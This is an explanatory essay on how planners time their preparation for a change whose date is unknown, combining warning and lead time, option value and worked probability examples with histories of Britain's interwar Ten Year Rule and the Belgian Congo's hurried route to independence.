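# How planners schedule preparation for a major change whose date is unknown

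## The problem of preparing for a change with no known date

Governments and organisations often have good reason to expect a large change but no way of knowing when it will come. A defence ministry may think a major war is possible during its officers' careers. Officials in an estuary city know that the sea is rising. The same difficulty arises with the end of colonial rule, the unification of a divided country, the replacement of encryption and the regulation of artificial intelligence. In each case, planners have to choose when to start preparing without a deadline to count back from, as an ordinary project manager would have.

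The *arrival date* is when the change takes effect. Since nobody knows it, planners do best to treat it as a probability distribution over possible dates. A *timeline* is a forecast of the arrival date and should give such a distribution, though people often report a single year. *Lead time* is the time from the decision to begin a preparation until it works. *Warning time* is the time from a signal that planners recognise and act on until the change arrives.

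Preparing too early or too late also causes losses. Money spent too early could have earned a return elsewhere, the equipment ages and needs upkeep, and the change may come in a form that the preparation does not fit. A planner who prepares too late suffers the losses that preparation would have prevented. Preparing at a constant, moderate level does not avoid the problem. In *Strategic Warning Time*, a thesis on New Zealand defence planning, Ball (1993) argued that a force held at an average level against every conceivable threat would be wasteful in quiet years and irresponsible in dangerous ones.

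### When waiting for a signal is safe

The cheapest plan is to do nothing until a signal appears. That is safe only if warning time is at least as long as lead time. (Cryptographers have a relative of this condition, Mosca's inequality, for deciding when to replace encryption.)

During the Cold War, NATO could not count on enough warning of an attack in central Europe to bring in American reinforcements. As Ball recounts, its planners assumed that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would need about four days to mount a very limited attack, nine to prepare a more ambitious one and two weeks for a campaign that threatened all of Western Europe. American plans allowed ten days to bring reinforcements to Europe, and the troops would probably need up to five more before they could fight. Reinforcement could therefore take fifteen days, one day longer than the warning NATO would have at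 best. The United States did not rely on that warning, and kept nearly six divisions' worth of troops and 27 fighter squadrons in Europe, along with stored equipment for the forces that would follow.

A 1973 Australian planning paper measured warning time from when the government accepted that a threat existed, not from when an analyst first noticed it. If the evidence appears eight years ahead and ministers take four years to believe it, only four years remain for a preparation that needs five. Ball thought warning usually fails because officials misread the indicators, or because governments believe them but still put off the expense. He cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who found that every major sudden attack of the twentieth century followed a long period of tension in which the victim's leaders knew that war was possible.

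Waiting for a clearer signal makes the problem worse. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, used Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that planners who count on unambiguous warning can suffer badly as a result. Part of the reason is that armies can almost never entirely conceal a major movement of troops and equipment but have a good chance of concealing their last preparations before an assault, according to the CIA's *Strategic Warning*. The early signs are visible but ambiguous, and the late ones may never appear or may leave political leaders only hours to decide.

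Warning time is also an estimate, and it can change. Hansard (1997) records a British defence minister telling Parliament that the warning time for a threat of general war ran to years and was getting longer. Australia's estimate, by contrast, shortened. According to The Strategist's *Why defence warning time requires urgent attention*, Australian governments from the mid-1970s to 2020 expected ten to fifteen years' warning of a serious military threat and meant to expand their forces once the warning came; the 2016 defence white paper foresaw no major threat before 2040. The Australian Department of Defence, in its *2020 Defence Strategic Update* (2020), told planners that they could no longer assume even ten years. In a *Speech* published by the department in July 2020, the defence minister said that the region had deteriorated in ways nobody could have predicted in 2016. The department's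 *2024 National Defence Strategy* (2024) repeated the judgement.

Australia had lost, with little notice, the time in which it had planned to prepare, though no attack had occurred. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2021), a think tank in Canberra, concluded that with so much less warning, the country needed a more capable force at a higher state of readiness.

### A worked example

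Suppose a change has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not already arrived, and preparing for it takes five years. A planner who starts now has a 22.6% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of finishing too late. A planner who waits five years to start will finish ten years from now, which raises the chance of finishing too late to 40.1% (1 − 0.95^10).

| The planner begins | Chance that the change arrives before the preparation works |
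|---|---|
| now | 22.6% |
| in 1 year | 26.5% |
| in 5 years | 40.1% |
| in 10 years | 53.7% |
| in 15 years | 64.2% |

The bottom row shows the harm in reporting a timeline as a single year. If the change has a 5% chance of happening each year, the average wait is twenty years. Someone who hears "about twenty years away" and allows five years to prepare will start in year fifteen, and will be late nearly two times in three.

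The top row shows that even the most prompt planner is late in more than one case in five, which may justify some quick but inferior protection in case the change comes early. *Hedging* means preparing for an outcome more than its probability alone would justify, because being caught unprepared would do serious harm.

A one-year delay matters only if the change arrives in the sixth year, after a prompt preparation would have been ready but before the delayed one is. The probability of that is 0.95^5 × 0.05, or 3.87%. Suppose the preparation costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if it is ready in time. The delay then adds 3.87 to the expected loss, but the planner keeps the 10 for another year, which is worth about 0.5 at 5% interest. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if the year brings something else worth about 3.4, most obviously knowledge.

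The planner would save the most by learning that the preparation is unnecessary, which would save the whole 10. If that were the only possible benefit of waiting, the planner would need a slightly better than one-in-three chance of learning it within the year to break even. News that leads to a cheaper or better design could also help justify waiting, but the improvement would have to be large.

If the chance really is 5% every year, a planner learns nothing from a year without incident and faces the same problem as before, so any argument that justified waiting last year justifies it again. *Deferral* means putting preparation off to a later time, as opposed to deciding never to prepare. In a case like this, the two are no different unless the planner can say what will have changed by the later date.

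The figure of 3.4 is rough, and most refinements lower it. The loss falls in the sixth year, and discounting it at the same 5% reduces the 3.87 to about 2.9. A planner who waits also never spends the 10 if the change arrives during that year, and this possibility is worth nearly another 0.5. With both corrections, the year's learning has to be worth about 1.9. Upkeep on the finished preparation would reduce that further. Being a year late also causes less than the full loss of 100 where unfinished work already helps. Half-trained emergency crews are of some use, for example, though half a flood wall may protect nobody.

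If the yearly chance of the change isn't a constant 5%, the case for starting now can be stronger or weaker. Suppose the chance is 1% a year for the first five years. If it stays at 1% in the sixth, a year's delay costs about 0.95, not much more than the interest. If it jumps to 10% in the sixth, the same delay costs 9.5. The decision to begin should depend on the risk in the year when the preparation would first be ready, not on today's risk, which is the same in both cases.

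### What waiting can be worth

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known its *option value*. The idea has two main sources. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed it for decisions such as whether to build on wild land, and called it quasi-option value. In their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated a firm's chance to invest as something like a financial option, which the firm uses up when it commits. They argued that the cost of the investment should include the value of the lost option.

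*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) compares building a factory now with waiting a year. The factory costs $800, has no other use, and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86.

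The $86 is the value of the information minus the loss from delay. A firm that waited a year and learned nothing would expect about $273, so delay alone loses $27. The information is therefore worth about $114. The planner in the worked example faces the same trade-off, with a loss of 3.87 from delay.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared the two traditions and wrote the value of information in a compact form. Let A and B be the eventual payoffs of two courses of action, both uncertain today. Then the value is

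E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left-hand term is the result of learning first and then choosing; the right-hand term is the result of choosing now, on averages. The difference is never negative, because nobody does worse on average by choosing with more knowledge. It is zero, though, if the same action would be best whatever the news. That is the position with a *robust measure*, a preparation worth making whether the change comes early, late or in another form. No news could cancel it, so waiting for news about it gains nothing.

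Waiting has option value under two conditions. The commitment must be hard to reverse, since a planner who can easily undo a preparation may as well start. Waiting must also bring information in time to be used. Fisher says that postponement has no value if the decision maker learns nothing by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from its guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about ignorance that waiting cannot resolve. Timing matters most for preparations with long lead times. A planner who needs five years to prepare is not helped by learning in year nine that the change will arrive in year ten.

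Even when both conditions hold, the value of waiting may be too small to affect the decision. In Pindyck's example, a firm that could build the factory for less than $642 should build at once, because the revenue it would lose by waiting exceeds what the information could save. He adds that irreversibility matters less to the decision the shorter the possible delay and the more it costs.

A firm that delays building a factory loses a year's revenue but can still build it the next year, whereas a planner who waits may find that the harm has grown or become permanent. According to the OECD, governments can neither recover the money they spend on controlling climate change nor reverse the warming that builds up while they wait. Because both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects, the general argument for caution does not settle which course is more cautious. Economists have built versions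 of this trade-off into formal models of when to regulate while still learning about the problem.

Long lead times weaken the case for waiting. In most models of investment, more uncertainty makes firms hold back. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that this holds when construction is quick, but that when construction takes long enough, more uncertainty can, over a certain range, raise investment. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* reports a similar reversal for plausible parameter values, with firms investing slightly earlier and building smaller plants. These models describe profit-seeking firms and may not apply to public preparation, but they weaken the common argument that it must be wise to wait when the future is very uncertain.

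There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the chance to learn for another year accounted for more than 75% of what respondents would pay, though only 158 people took part.

### Four ways of scheduling

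Planners who have to act without an arrival date mostly use one of four methods, or some mixture of them.

A *fixed calendar* sets a date for each step and keeps it even when new information arrives. It helps many organisations coordinate, and it works well when the planner controls the date of the change, as a legislature does when it decides when a law takes effect. When the change has causes outside the planner's control, the calendar depends on a guess about when it will happen and includes no way to correct that guess.

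A *rolling assumption* is a planning assumption whose horizon planners renew at intervals, so that its end never comes nearer. The best-known case is Britain's Ten Year Rule of 1919, under which the armed services were to expect no great war for ten years. An expected warning period can also become a rolling assumption. If a ministry counts on ten years' notice and has seen no signal, it can infer that the next ten years are safe, and infer the same again a year later. Kim Beazley, Australia's defence minister in the late 1980s, objected to this reading. He wanted warning time used to set priorities for preparation, not treated as a period free of threat. In the worked example, an assumption of ten safe years has a 59.9% chance of proving right each time someone makes it. A planner who renews it every year will never start preparing, and so will be unprepared when the change eventually comes.

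A *trigger* is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that starts an action or a review. Because it ties spending to evidence, it is the natural way to collect option value. It also has all the difficulties of warning, since the event must come at least one lead time before the change, someone must be watching for it, and the people in charge must act when it occurs. To help with the last of these, the American military strategy of 1992, which Ball quotes, had planners draw up responses beforehand, on the view that leaders are more likely to use a warning if they already have options to choose from.

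The remaining method is to start the slowest items now and leave the rest until there is a signal. Suppose that, in the worked example, design, legal powers and training take three of the five years and cost 2 of the 10, while construction takes the other two years and costs the other 8. A planner who does the slow, cheap part now can hold back four-fifths of the money and still be ready within two years of a signal, instead of five.

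## Britain's Ten Year Rule, 1919 to 1932

On 15 August 1919, nine months after the armistice, the British War Cabinet told the armed services to draw up their spending estimates on the assumption that Britain and its empire would not fight a great war for ten years and would not need an expeditionary force for such a war. Historians call this instruction the Ten Year Rule. Its purpose was financial. Peden (2009), in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939*, explains that it helped the Chancellor of the Exchequer get the cuts he needed to balance the budget.

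Three days later the prime minister, David Lloyd George, told the House of Commons why the cuts had to fall on defence (Hansard, 1919). He said that the state had to pay pensions and the interest on its debts, and that cutting education would be a poor saving, which left only armaments for a large reduction. He thought conditions favoured one because that generation was unlikely to be very eager for war.

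At first the ten years had a fixed end. In March 1923 an MP asked whether the services still had to assume no great war for ten years from 1919, and the prime minister confirmed that they did (Hansard, 1923). Taken literally, his answer meant that about six and a half years remained. The following February a new prime minister restated the instruction, with the proviso that the services should still provide for expanding their trained units in an emergency (Hansard, 1924).

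### How the ten years came to roll

The economic historian M. M. Postan notes in *Introductory*, the opening chapter of his official history of British war production, that the assumption varied somewhat from year to year and from service to service. In July 1928 the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs discussed defence policy, agreed that the services should frame their estimates on the single assumption that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". The committee would review the assumption every year, and any department could ask to discuss it.

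Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, had persuaded the committee to make the change. The historian Jonathan Fennell writes in *Interwar*, a chapter on the British and Commonwealth armies, that Churchill wanted the services to hold back mass production until the international situation required it, but did not mean to stop them from developing new ideas. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could say at any given moment that war was impossible for the next ten years, but the committee adopted the formula.

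Balfour questioned how certain the forecast was, but the new wording had another defect that would have remained even if the forecast had been sound. Under the 1919 instruction, a planner could count back from August 1929, so a job that took five years had to begin by August 1924. Under the 1928 formula, the safe period always ended ten years from the current date, so the start date for the same job was always five years away. The table compares the two, supposing that the 1928 formula had applied from 1919.

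| Year in which the planner asks | Latest start for a five-year job, if the ten years run from 1919 | Latest start, if the ten years run from the day of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 1924 | 1924 |
| 1922 | 1924 | 1927 |
| 1925 | 1924 (one year late) | 1930 |
| 1928 | 1924 (four years late) | 1933 |
| 1931 | 1924 (seven years late) | 1936 |

The yearly review was a sensible precaution, and the committee could have kept it without moving the end date. At each review, the end would then have been a year nearer and more of the long jobs would have been due to start. Instead, the formula stayed in force until ministers cancelled it, and they would cancel it only if they saw a threat. Britain was in effect relying on seeing a threat early enough to finish the long jobs before war began.

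Britain has done something similar since. Dorman, in *The New 'Ten Year Rule' and the Defence 'Commentariat'*, argues that in its 2010 defence review Britain planned to reorganise its forces for conflicts after 2020 and assumed that it would enter no new ones before then. The 2015 review described the threats as immediate, yet postponed the target by five years, to 2025.

### What happened to lead times

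Holding back mass production avoids stockpiling weapons that will soon be obsolete. But it works only if industry can start production quickly when the orders come, and British industry became less able to do so over the 1920s and early 1930s.

Warships took longest. Postan estimates that re-equipping the fleet with modern ships would have taken about fifteen years at the replacement rate Britain accepted in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which is longer than the ten years of assumed peace. Even someone who fully believed the assumption, and wanted a modern fleet by the end of it, had no reason to build more slowly than the treaty allowed, but Britain did. The shipyards were also shrinking. By 1935 their insured labour force was about 157,000, roughly half its size in the early 1920s, and by 1939 the number of suitable berths was half that of 1930. Postan attributes the loss of labour to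 a long depression in shipbuilding, which more naval orders might have softened but could hardly have prevented.

Britain had lost most of its plant for making army weapons before the Ten Year Rule began to renew automatically. By 1923 the government had closed or disposed of all the wartime National Munition Factories except one, which it kept in reserve. Three older state factories remained. Employment at the largest, Woolwich, fell from 65,000 in 1918 to fewer than 7,000 by 1933, and at the Waltham gunpowder factory it fell from about 5,730 to 354. Britain had at least four great private armament firms in 1913, but in 1934 only Vickers-Armstrong was still a full-scale arms maker.

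New weapons then took years to reach the troops. The War Office chose the Bren light machine gun in 1933, and the army received the first British-made batch at the end of 1937. A design for the 2-pounder, a modern tank and anti-tank gun, existed in the early 1930s, but the War Office ordered none until December 1935, and the first arrived in April 1937.

Skilled labour was the hardest shortage to fix in the aircraft industry. In *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, the next chapter of the same history, Postan describes an Air Ministry survey from the late summer of 1938. To finish the current programme on time, the aircraft firms would have had to grow from just over 60,000 workers in September to well over 180,000 the following January. They could absorb new workers at no more than 8% a month, and at that rate a workforce takes more than fourteen months to triple. Britain had over a million and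 a half unemployed at the end of 1937, but the firms lacked trained workers and the means to quickly train more.

The government could shorten some of these delays by changing its methods. The Air Ministry's new head of production proposed that the main aircraft firms subcontract at least 35% of their outstanding orders, which would take the work to existing labour elsewhere. In the first half of 1939, aircraft deliveries exceeded the programme in every month except April.

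Aircraft also provide the best argument for Churchill's policy of waiting. In the mid-1930s high-speed monoplanes, all-metal construction and new engines were about to make existing types obsolete, and the Air Staff did not want squadrons full of outdated aircraft. Britain could take advantage of the new designs because the Air Ministry had rationed its few orders among about sixteen firms during the years of low spending, to keep the core of the industry alive. The firms earned little, and one, Westland, tried making stainless-steel beer barrels. They fell behind foreign competitors in equipment for mass production, but their design teams and factories survived.

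Tank development received less support. The army was free to experiment, as Churchill had intended, but it had little equipment for doing so. Design depended almost entirely on a few people at Vickers-Armstrong, and as late as 1937 the army used wooden dummies in place of heavier tanks on manoeuvres.

### From cancellation to rearmament

Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931 and attacked Shanghai early in 1932. The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three services, had grown increasingly impatient with the rule and blamed it for serious deficiencies in all three. They made a final protest after the Shanghai attack, and the Cabinet cancelled the rule in March 1932. War with Germany began seven and a half years later, which was enough time for a five-year programme if it had started promptly.

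Cancelling the rule did not lead to immediate rearmament. Army spending fell to its lowest point between the wars in 1932–33, the financial year that began just after the cancellation. The Defence Requirements Committee, which was to draw up a programme for the worst deficiencies, did not begin work until November 1933. The government was still hoping for an international disarmament agreement.

The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935) quotes a February 1934 memorandum from the Secretary of State for Air. He was "gravely perturbed" by how much more other powers were doing, but his programme for the year added only two new squadrons for home defence and formed two others that had existed on paper. He thought it unwise to go further while the disarmament convention was undecided. He also presented the years needed to train men, buy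 land for aerodromes and construct buildings as an obstacle to doing more, although they were a good reason to begin at once.

The Defence Requirements Committee reported the same month. It named Germany as the ultimate potential enemy and proposed a five-year programme. From then on the Chiefs of Staff planned to be ready for war by 1939, the year it began. Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor, did not believe that Germany would be ready for war within five years, and according to Fennell he recommended spreading the army's programme over a longer period. The Cabinet halved the army's share, which the committee had put at £10 million a year.

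The programme was also out of date. Gibbs points out in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament policy, that the programme was meant to complete plans the services had made in the 1920s for a much safer world. Ministers did not admit this until July 1935, and they did not adopt programmes designed for the new dangers until early 1936, four years after cancelling the rule.

Treasury limits and a policy of not disturbing normal trade slowed rearmament for another two years. Peden, in *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, defends some of this caution. Rearmament diverted industry from exports and increased imports, and even the economist John Maynard Keynes, who might have been expected to favour more spending, thought the balance of payments was the main difficulty. Ministers were trying to deter Germany indefinitely, which required an economy that could bear the cost for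 years. Peden thinks they would probably have taken greater economic risks in 1938 if they had known war would come in September 1939.

When war came, Britain had 146 armoured vehicles, while Germany had built 3,890. Production was catching up by the first half of 1940, when Britain and France together made 1,412 tanks and Germany made 558. In December 1938 the Cabinet Secretary had remarked that there was not much wrong with the scale of the preparations, but that he wished they had started a year earlier. Britain had cancelled the Ten Year Rule almost two years before the Defence Requirements Committee reported, so starting preparations at the cancellation would have gained more than the year he wanted.

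### How much difference the rule made

Defence spending collapsed after 1919, but much of the fall came from demobilisation. The army alone cost £974 million in 1918–19 and £45.4 million in 1922–23. Totals for all the services in 1919–20 are unreliable. International School History's *The Ten Year Rule* gives £692 million without a breakdown, and a figure of £766 million also circulates. The two figures evidently count different things, and neither is a safe baseline for measuring the cuts without knowing what it includes. *The Ten Year Rule*'s figure of £115 million for 1921–22 is also doubtful, because the army alone cost £95.1 million that year.

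The figures are better from 1924–25 onward. The table shows total spending, from Fennell, and spending on weapons and warlike stores, from Postan. The second column is the sum of figures for the individual services, which Postan's history compiled on slightly different bases, with a margin of error of rather less than 5%.

| Financial year | Total defence spending (£ million) | Weapons and stores (£ million, approximate) |
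|---|---|---|
| 1924–25 | 114.7 | 22.5 |
| 1925–26 | 119.4 | 23.9 |
| 1926–27 | 116.7 | 25.2 |
| 1927–28 | 117.4 | 25.7 |
| 1928–29 | 113.5 | 24.1 |
| 1929–30 | 113.0 | 24.5 |
| 1930–31 | 110.5 | 21.1 |
| 1931–32 | 107.3 | 20.8 |
| 1932–33 | 103.0 | 20.1 |
| 1933–34 | 107.9 | – |
| 1934–35 | 113.9 | – |
| 1935–36 | 136.9 | – |
| 1936–37 | 186.1 | – |
| 1937–38 | 262.1 | – |
| 1938–39 | 382.5 | – |

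For decades historians treated the rule as the basis of Treasury control over the armed services from 1919 to 1932. Postan wrote that the government, acting on the rule, let the forces and their equipment run down. In the mid-1980s John Ferris showed that this account was wrong for the early years. The Treasury's power to cut service budgets was far from unlimited between 1919 and 1926, and the rule had little effect on the services' policies before 1924. Historians have disputed the older view less for the years after 1925, when the rule did strengthen the Treasury's position, though some now think its effect was modest even then.

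The spending totals fit the revised view. Spending was fairly steady in the mid-1920s, while the rule was in force. As a share of national output, it was not much lower than in the years before the First World War, and it fell only from 2.9% in 1927–28 to 2.7% in 1930–31. Fennell connects the rolling formula with the fall in army spending from £44.2 million to £40.5 million in 1928–29. But that financial year began in April, three months before the committee adopted the formula, and army spending did not fall the following year.

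The Cabinet cancelled the rule in 1932, but total defence spending did not pass its 1924–25 level until 1935–36. This delay is stronger evidence that the rule was not the main thing holding budgets down. The slump, the Treasury's fear of deficits and the hope of disarmament all continued after the rule ended.

However, only about a fifth of total spending went on weapons and stores, so the budget could hold steady while the equipment grew old. The rule may also have helped the Treasury refuse increases, which would not show in the spending figures. The Admiralty wanted an expensive build-up against Japan, and Maurer (2012) describes how Churchill's economic policies brought him into conflict with the navy's leaders over it. The air force's experience suggests that a shortage of money could limit expansion even without a rule against it. The government decided in 1923 to raise the home air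 force to 52 squadrons, but it never provided enough money, and the force had 42 at the beginning of 1934.

Gibbs attributes the unfinished programmes of 1933 to a combination of the rule, the foreign policy assumptions that had made it acceptable, and a shortage of money that the slump made worse. Judging by the budgets, the rule was probably the least important of the three. It had more effect on the timing of long projects, because after 1928 planners no longer had a date by which to begin them.

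### Whether the forecast was wrong

As a forecast, the 1919 decision was correct with ten years to spare. The July 1928 formula was also correct when the committee adopted it, since the ten years it then covered ended in July 1938. It became false in September 1929, when war was first less than ten years away, but the Cabinet kept it for another two and a half years. Nobody in 1929 could have known that the assumption had just stopped being true, and Peden warns that later events can lead historians to judge the policies of the 1920s unfairly.

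Even while the assumption of ten years without a major war was true, it was a poor guide to when to start preparing. To be ready for September 1939, a five-year programme had to start by September 1934, and a fifteen-year renewal of the fleet by September 1924. A planner who applied the rule in 1928 would have scheduled the five-year programme to start in 1933, which was early enough. If the rule had still been in force in 1933, the start would have moved to 1938, which was too late.

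## Two political timetables overtaken by events: the Belgian Congo and German unification

British ministers under the Ten Year Rule kept pushing back the date of a possible war. In the Belgian Congo and divided Germany, politicians and their critics drew up timetables for gradual change over years or decades, but the change came much sooner. The people subject to those timetables did much to shorten them.

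### A plan for 1985

Belgium had governed the Congo since 1908, and in the mid-1950s few Belgian politicians gave it much thought. The statesman Paul-Henri Spaak claimed that the colony came up in cabinet once a year, when the ministers of agriculture and colonies quarrelled over Congolese sugar. Mantels (2005) repeats his remark in *Voorbode van een nieuwe tijd* when describing how this indifference ended.

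In December 1955 Jef van Bilsen, a former journalist in the Congo who taught at the colonial institute in Antwerp, published a thirty-year plan for the political emancipation of Belgian Africa. He wanted Belgium to begin with the economy by raising Congolese wages and giving Congolese workers the same legal terms as Europeans. He also wanted it to repeal discriminatory rules and encourage a class of farmers and small traders, who he thought would steady a society in upheaval. The Congolese would gain political rights and representative institutions, and eventually an independent federation still associated with Belgium. He thought thirty years a reasonable time for all this, which put independence at about 1985.

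Tödt (2021), in *Centrifugal forces of decolonization (1957–1960)*, found that Belgian colonial planners were already talking of 1985 at the end of the Second World War, because it would be the centenary of the Congo Free State, King Leopold II's private colony. Van Bilsen added a programme of work and a reason to start at once. He argued that the independence movement would reach the Congo whatever Belgium did, and that Belgium could still steer it, but that in a few years it would be too late.

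Van Bilsen's thirty years is best understood as a lead time for preparation, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast of when independence would come. His argument did not guarantee that the preparations would be finished before independence, and his own warning implied that they might not be.

Colonial circles dismissed the plan as revolutionary. Belgium justified its rule as a civilising mission, so its right to rule would lapse once the mission was complete. Mantels suggests that those who profited from the colony were content for the mission never to end. One of the highest honours a Congolese person could receive at the time was a card of civic merit, which let the holder into cafés for whites.

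The plan was better received among the *évolués*, the small class of educated Congolese, who passed round a French version in 1956. It reached the editors of *Conscience africaine*, an independent Catholic paper in Léopoldville, now Kinshasa. On 30 June 1956, four years to the day before independence, they published a manifesto that also allowed thirty years for emancipation. They rejected the lasting Belgian authority that van Bilsen had in mind and insisted on a single state with full autonomy. But they never used the word "independence" and closed by wishing the Belgian king long life.

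The government in Brussels chose not to reply, partly because it suspected that the opposition Christian Democrats were behind the manifesto. In August ABAKO, a cultural association of the Kongo people, published a much harsher one. According to AfricaMuseum's *The First Elections*, ABAKO demanded immediate independence, whereas the first manifesto had requested it in the long term.

### From thirty years to five months

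Belgium's own reforms moved slowly. Expert commissions began discussing a law on town government in 1948, and Belgium enacted it in March 1957, the month Ghana became independent. The first elections under the law took place in only three cities. ABAKO won eight of the ten mayoralties in Léopoldville, and its leader, Joseph Kasavubu, used his inaugural speech as a mayor to call for general elections and internal autonomy.

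In 1958 the colonial minister appointed a working group on the Congo's political future. It consulted 212 Congolese but had no Congolese members. Its report, delivered on 24 December, described new institutions in detail but gave no timetable and did not mention independence. By then Charles de Gaulle had offered the neighbouring French colonies a vote on independence. Patrice Lumumba, who led a new nationalist party, the Mouvement National Congolais (MNC), had also returned by then from a pan-African conference in Ghana, demanding an immediate end to colonial rule. On 4 January 1959 riots broke out in Léopoldville after the authorities banned an ABAKO meeting. The colonial forces took three days to suppress them, and Tödt cites estimates of 250 to 400 dead.

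On 13 January the Belgian government announced for the first time that it intended to lead the Congo to independence. It scheduled local elections for the end of the year and provincial councils for the following March, but set no dates for later steps. Tamamura (2022), in *Belgian Strategy on Granting the “Independence” of the Congo*, reconstructed what followed from Belgian cabinet minutes and American diplomatic papers, and found that much of the Congolese reaction came from the vagueness of the schedule. Over the next few months one party after another proposed its own dates.

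| Announced | By whom | What they proposed | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1955 | Van Bilsen | Independence in about 1985 | 30 years |
| June 1956 | *Conscience africaine* | Full emancipation within thirty years | 30 years |
| January 1959 | Belgian government | Independence, with no date | not stated |
| April 1959 | The MNC and other parties | A national government in January 1961, which would set the date | at least 21 months |
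| October 1959 | Belgian government | A transition of up to about four years | about 4 years |
| December 1959 | Belgian government | Independence during 1960 | about a year at most |
| January 1960 | Round Table conference | Independence on 30 June 1960 | 5 months |

The government could have chosen something in between. In August 1959 André Schöller, the colony's vice-governor-general, recommended setting up national institutions by May 1961. He thought the Congolese would tolerate two years at most. The colonial minister, Maurice Van Hemelrijck, went further and asked the cabinet on 2 September to create a Congolese parliament and government by the end of 1960. His colleagues refused to go beyond the January declaration. The prime minister, Gaston Eyskens, spoke of Belgium's duty to lead the Congolese to maturity, and Van Hemelrijck resigned.

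Six weeks later his successor, Auguste De Schryver, announced national assemblies for August or September 1960 after all. They would have limited powers and up to four years to complete a constitution. Meanwhile people in Léopoldville province were refusing to pay taxes or recognise the courts, and several parties boycotted the December elections. In the port of Matadi and other parts of the lower Congo, just over 1% of the electorate voted. On 15 December De Schryver told parliament that the Congo would gain independence in 1960, although in September the cabinet had thought it too hasty to create even a Congolese government by then.

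The Round Table conference opened in Brussels on 20 January 1960. Ministers had planned to collect recommendations without votes, and most Belgian delegates expected the Congolese to disagree among themselves. But the Congolese had formed a common front the day before the opening, and they insisted that the government commit itself to the results. They asked for 1 June as the date of independence. On 27 January the Belgians offered a choice of 30 June or 15 July, and the conference chose 30 June.

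### What Belgium had left until last

The army is the clearest example of how the shorter timetable affected the preparations. The Force Publique, the colonial army, had appointed only white officers since its foundation in 1885. Leloup (2015), in *Maintenir une hiérarchie des races*, searched the colonial archives for the reasons and found no discussion of African officers between 1908 and 1945.

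In 1947 the army's commander, General Auguste Gilliaert, proposed training Congolese officers at the Royal Military School in Brussels, and thought they could be ready in five to ten years. The colony's advisory council was reluctant. Officials believed that Belgian authority depended on the prestige of white people, which would suffer if Africans saw Belgium's labourers and beggars. The council did approve a secondary school to prepare boys for military careers, but problems with money and paperwork delayed it until 1954.

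The course consisted of a preparatory year and six years of secondary school. According to *Les soldats de Bula Matari* (2022), a social history of the force, the school had room for 300 pupils. The first could go to Brussels in September 1961 for another three years of training. The first officers could therefore be ready about ten years after the school opened. Had it opened when Gilliaert first proposed it, they could have been ready in about 1957.

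| Preparation | Start | First results due |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary school for future officers | 1954 | Cadets to Brussels in 1961, officers in about 1964 |
| School for warrant officers | September 1959 | July 1961 |
| School for second lieutenants | planned for September 1960 | 1962 |
| Emergency group of 22 officer candidates | April 1960 | 1963 |

Every date in the last column falls after independence. The army had turned down at least one way to save time. In February 1957 an official suggested filling the secondary school's empty upper classes with civilian pupils who were further along in their studies and would have reached Brussels several years early. The proposal failed largely because Gilliaert's successor, General Émile Janssens, wanted to keep the existing programme.

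Janssens also resisted promoting experienced Congolese sergeants to warrant officer, a quicker remedy that needed no school. The governor-general suggested it around the turn of 1958. Janssens gave way in October 1959 and promoted nine men, then promoted 24 more in April 1960 under pressure from the minister. On independence day the army had 33 Congolese warrant officers and no Congolese officers. The emergency group had left for Brussels ten weeks earlier, against Janssens's advice.

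Weiss (2012) reports in *The Congo's Independence Struggle Viewed Fifty Years Later* that about 3,000 Congolese had attended Catholic seminaries by independence, where the teaching was rigorous and included Latin and Greek. He therefore calls the common statement that the Congo had only sixteen university graduates very misleading. More than 500 Congolese were active priests, though the Church forbade them to take political or administrative posts. Weiss agrees that there were no Congolese doctors, lawyers or engineers. The colony had opened its first secondary schools for boys not intending to become priests only in 1946–47, and its first university in 1954, so the shortage of graduates had the same cause as the shortage of officers.

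Weiss thinks that lack of experience was a bigger problem than lack of education. Belgium had kept even well-educated Congolese in junior posts, and they had never directed the administration they were about to inherit. Tödt counts 22 former clerks among the 38 ministers in the first Congolese government. Legum, in *The Belgian Congo (II) Towards Independence*, written just before the handover, noted that many of the leaders at the Round Table had never met before, and he reported that nobody was optimistic.

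The army mutinied within five days of independence. Janssens had written on a blackboard, in front of his men, that "before independence" equalled "after independence". He later explained that he was reminding the soldiers that their duties had not changed, but they took it to mean that nothing would change for them, when former clerks had just become ministers. The soldiers also complained about pay, but Leloup regards the absence of African officers as the main cause of the mutiny. Almost all the Belgian officials fled, leaving ministries with nobody trained to run them, and on 11 July the mining province of Katanga declared itself independent.

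Weiss, who was there in 1960 and shared the elation at the result of the Round Table, came to suspect that the Congolese would have been far better off if independence had come a few years later. By then they might have gained experience in senior posts, and their parties might have united, as those in most of West Africa had. He accepts that Belgian interests would still have tried to detach Katanga and that the Cold War powers would still have interfered. Tödt doubts that more graduates could have achieved much against such forces.

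Extra time would have helped only if Belgium had used it for the slow preparations. The October 1959 timetable allowed about four years, so it would have ended around the time the first class of cadets was due to qualify. Even if everything had gone to plan, the Congo would have begun independence with a few newly commissioned lieutenants under Belgian commanders.

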